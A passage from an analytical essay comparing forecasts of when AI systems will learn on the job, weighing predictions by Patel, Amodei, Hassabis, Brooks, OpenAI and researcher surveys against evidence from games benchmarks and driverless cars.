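Company executives did much worse. Brooks has collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true. Ford, for example, said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services by 2021. Driverless taxis arrived later than promised, in limited areas and with people on call to help.

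Surveys of researchers have a different weakness. Small changes in wording produce very different dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. A year earlier, the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164.

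A narrower question in Grace's 2016 survey is closer to one of the milestones. Researchers estimated when AI would be able to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice, after playing it for less than ten minutes. Their median answer was about twelve years, or 2028. That estimate now looks about right or slightly late, although the 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not quite settle the question because its games are simpler than many commercial ones.

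A forecast can also come true without the consequences people expected. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI system would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. In February 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel agreed that this had happened. But he had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work, and it had not. He attributed this to AI systems' inability to learn on the job.

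### Forecasts of learning on the job

Patel (2025) explained his view in an essay that June. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that the models did not improve. He argued that a human editor who started at the same level would notice what worked with the audience and get better.

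He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone with a new student for every attempt. When one student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor could, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but thought seven years was long enough to find one, since the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier.

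He expected the chance of lasting learning arriving to vary from year to year. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold a year, but he thought this could not continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. If lasting learning had not arrived by then, he expected progress towards it to slow.

One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that their only serious disagreement was about this date. He gave even odds that lasting adaptation would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up AI research so much that an invention otherwise due in 2032 would arrive a few months after that milestone. In the scenario, developers start with a crude method, retraining a model on data from its work every week and later every day.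 Cursor Tab already works somewhat like this.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged Patel's claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from the way people learn. He thinks people mostly notice whether something went well and adjust, which a model could also do. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, and he argued that matching them would be a very large step because of the computation available. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷. If a model learned as much from each operation as a person does, one training run would be worth more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning.

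In December 2025, Patel added that developers were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models would soon pick up such skills at work. The spending is some evidence that developers did not expect human-like learning within months. But it is only weak evidence against a date two or three years away, because a company can earn back the cost of a new skill before then.

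Amodei was more optimistic in his February 2026 interview, saying there was "a good chance" that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two. Patel also asked how long it would be before he had no preference between a human editor with six months' experience and an AI that had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, which he called roughly 50/50, and was 95% to 99% confident that it would happen within ten.

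gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) discussed another optimistic forecast, that continual learning would be solved in 2026, along with sceptics' view that 2028 was more likely. With less than a month of 2026 left, no publicly known system passes Patel's test.

A small play-money prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, put the chance at 40% in October 2025. Its rules require a major conceptual advance that applies to general language models, not just a paper with good results. But an advance that let models handle long inputs with less decline in performance would count, so the market could resolve to yes even if an AI editor still learned nothing lasting.

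#### Revisions since the summer of 2026

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that Hassabis now expects artificial general intelligence sooner than he did before. In April he considered it very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets quote different earlier figures, so his forecast may not have shortened this steadily.

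He defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which should include learning that lasts. In an interview with Kantrowitz published by CMSWire, he said that one or two more big breakthroughs might be needed, and gave continual learning, better memory and more efficient use of long inputs as examples. His October date therefore implies that any such breakthroughs will come within three years. 澎湃新闻 links his new date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. That progress is evidence of what trained models can do in biology, but not of whether they can keep learning at work.

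OpenAI has set targets rather than made a forecast. In October 2025, it said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it said it had met the first goal and kept the date for the second. Meeting the first goal makes the second more believable, but OpenAI judged its own success. An automated researcher might also work well from detailed notes and a shared code base without passing Patel's test.

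In 2018, Brooks predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he now says he was too optimistic. He thinks language models would need a memory of particular events and probably continuous updates to the model. He also predicted that no AI system before 2030 would have an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, in which each day differs from the last. He still lists that prediction as open.

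### Why the dates differ

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Must the system itself keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50% by 2032 | Yes |
| *AI 2027* contributor, replying to Patel | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Prediction market, October 2025 | A major advance in how models learn from their input | 40% before 2027 | No |
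| Amodei, February 2026 | An AI editor is as good as a human one after six months | About 50% by early 2027 to early 2029 | No, if its input holds enough |
| OpenAI, target set in October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not specified |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Yes, by his definition |
| Brooks, January 2018 | AI has an ongoing existence like a mouse's | Not before 2030 | Yes |

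Patel and Amodei both use the example of a video editor but apply different tests. Patel asks whether the AI learns as a person does, while Amodei, in his interview, was answering a question about whether its work is as good as a person's. An AI that read every past edit on its first day, did excellent work and never improved could pass Amodei's test but not Patel's. Critics who say AI cannot adapt would still have a case against that AI, since it might not cope when the audience's taste changed.

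#### Can long inputs and notes replace lasting learning?

Amodei thinks a model's broad training and its ability to learn from its input may be enough for most purposes. He said a million tokens can hold days of human learning. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours, or eight working days, to read a million words. Someone who did nothing but read at work for six months, or about 125 working days, would read roughly 15 million words, so a model would need room for that many to take in as much text. Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 10 to 100 million tokens.

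Patel objected that input lengths had grown quickly until about 2023 and then levelled off, and that models handle very long inputs less well. Amodei replied that this was an engineering problem of training models on longer inputs and finding enough memory to serve them. But even a model that could read everything would have to judge which old lessons still applied, and agents often got that wrong when their tasks changed.

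They also disagreed about what coding agents prove. Amodei said that engineers rarely complain that Claude has not worked at the company for a year, since it can read the code and learn in minutes what might take a new employee months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code base already records much of what a worker needs to know. A podcast editor's sense of what will bore an audience may not be written down anywhere. Their disagreement probably depends mainly on whether most jobs leave records as good as a code base. If they do, Amodei's route could work soon; otherwise, someone has to find a way for the system to learn from doing the work.

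The newsletter Interconnects objected to Patel's goal itself, which it called a dream of making language models more like humans. On this view, a model can be very useful without learning the way an employee does. That is a reasonable forecast of usefulness, but it does not answer critics whose claim is about adaptation.

#### Will AI speed up the research?

Suppose lasting learning needed seven years of research from June 2025 at the 2025 pace, which matches Patel's date. By December 2026, one and a half years of that work would be done and five and a half would remain. The remaining work would finish in mid-2032 at the 2025 pace, in late 2029 at 1.9 times that pace (METR's estimate for progress at Anthropic), and in early 2028 at five times that pace. Different assumptions about the pace of research could explain most of the gap between Patel and the *AI 2027* contributor.

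The calculation treats all research as equally easy to speed up. METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks, but continual learning may depend more on an idea nobody has had yet, or on experiments that take months however quickly agents write the code. OpenAI's researchers reported that Codex had contributed key insights to a recent model. This makes it more plausible than it was a year ago that AI can also speed up the search for new ideas, but their reports do not measure any such speedup.

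### Why neither games nor roads give a date

Scores on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect within six months. Learning over months of work will probably improve more slowly, because each trial takes longer. A developer can run a game, find the mistake, change the harness and try again the same day. If a job takes six months to learn, the developer could complete only two such rounds a year, although simulated jobs might shorten each round.

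Games also have clear results, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how much this matters in software engineering (SWE). It forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing certain programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. For 90% reliability, the forecast was only for tasks that would take a person hours or days. An agent can therefore handle enormous projects of one kind and still be unreliable at much shorter ones. An employer who wants an assistant to learn for six months needs reliability, and often has no quick way to check whether it has learned the right thing.

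The games show that researchers can improve agents quickly once they have a precise test. A good test of learning on the job might have the same effect, which is a reason to take the earlier forecasts seriously.

Driverless cars are an equally poor guide, but they suggest too long a wait. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. A driverless car has to be at least that reliable to be acceptable, and proving that takes a great deal of driving. An AI editor that made one bad cut a week could still be worth using, because someone could undo the cut. Car companies also had to build vehicles, map streets and satisfy regulators, whereas a software company can offer a new model to millions of people in a day.

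Self-driving car companies relied on central retraining and had good reasons not to let each car change its own driving, so their slow progress was not a failed attempt at lasting adaptation. The delay shows how hard it was to make driving safe through central retraining, not how long it would take to build a system that learns by itself. The missed promises are still a reason to discount confident dates from people who sell the product, including Amodei and Hassabis. In jobs where a mistake could injure someone, such as nursing or operating heavy machinery, employers may keep AI systems frozen for the same reasons, even after developers know how to let them learn.
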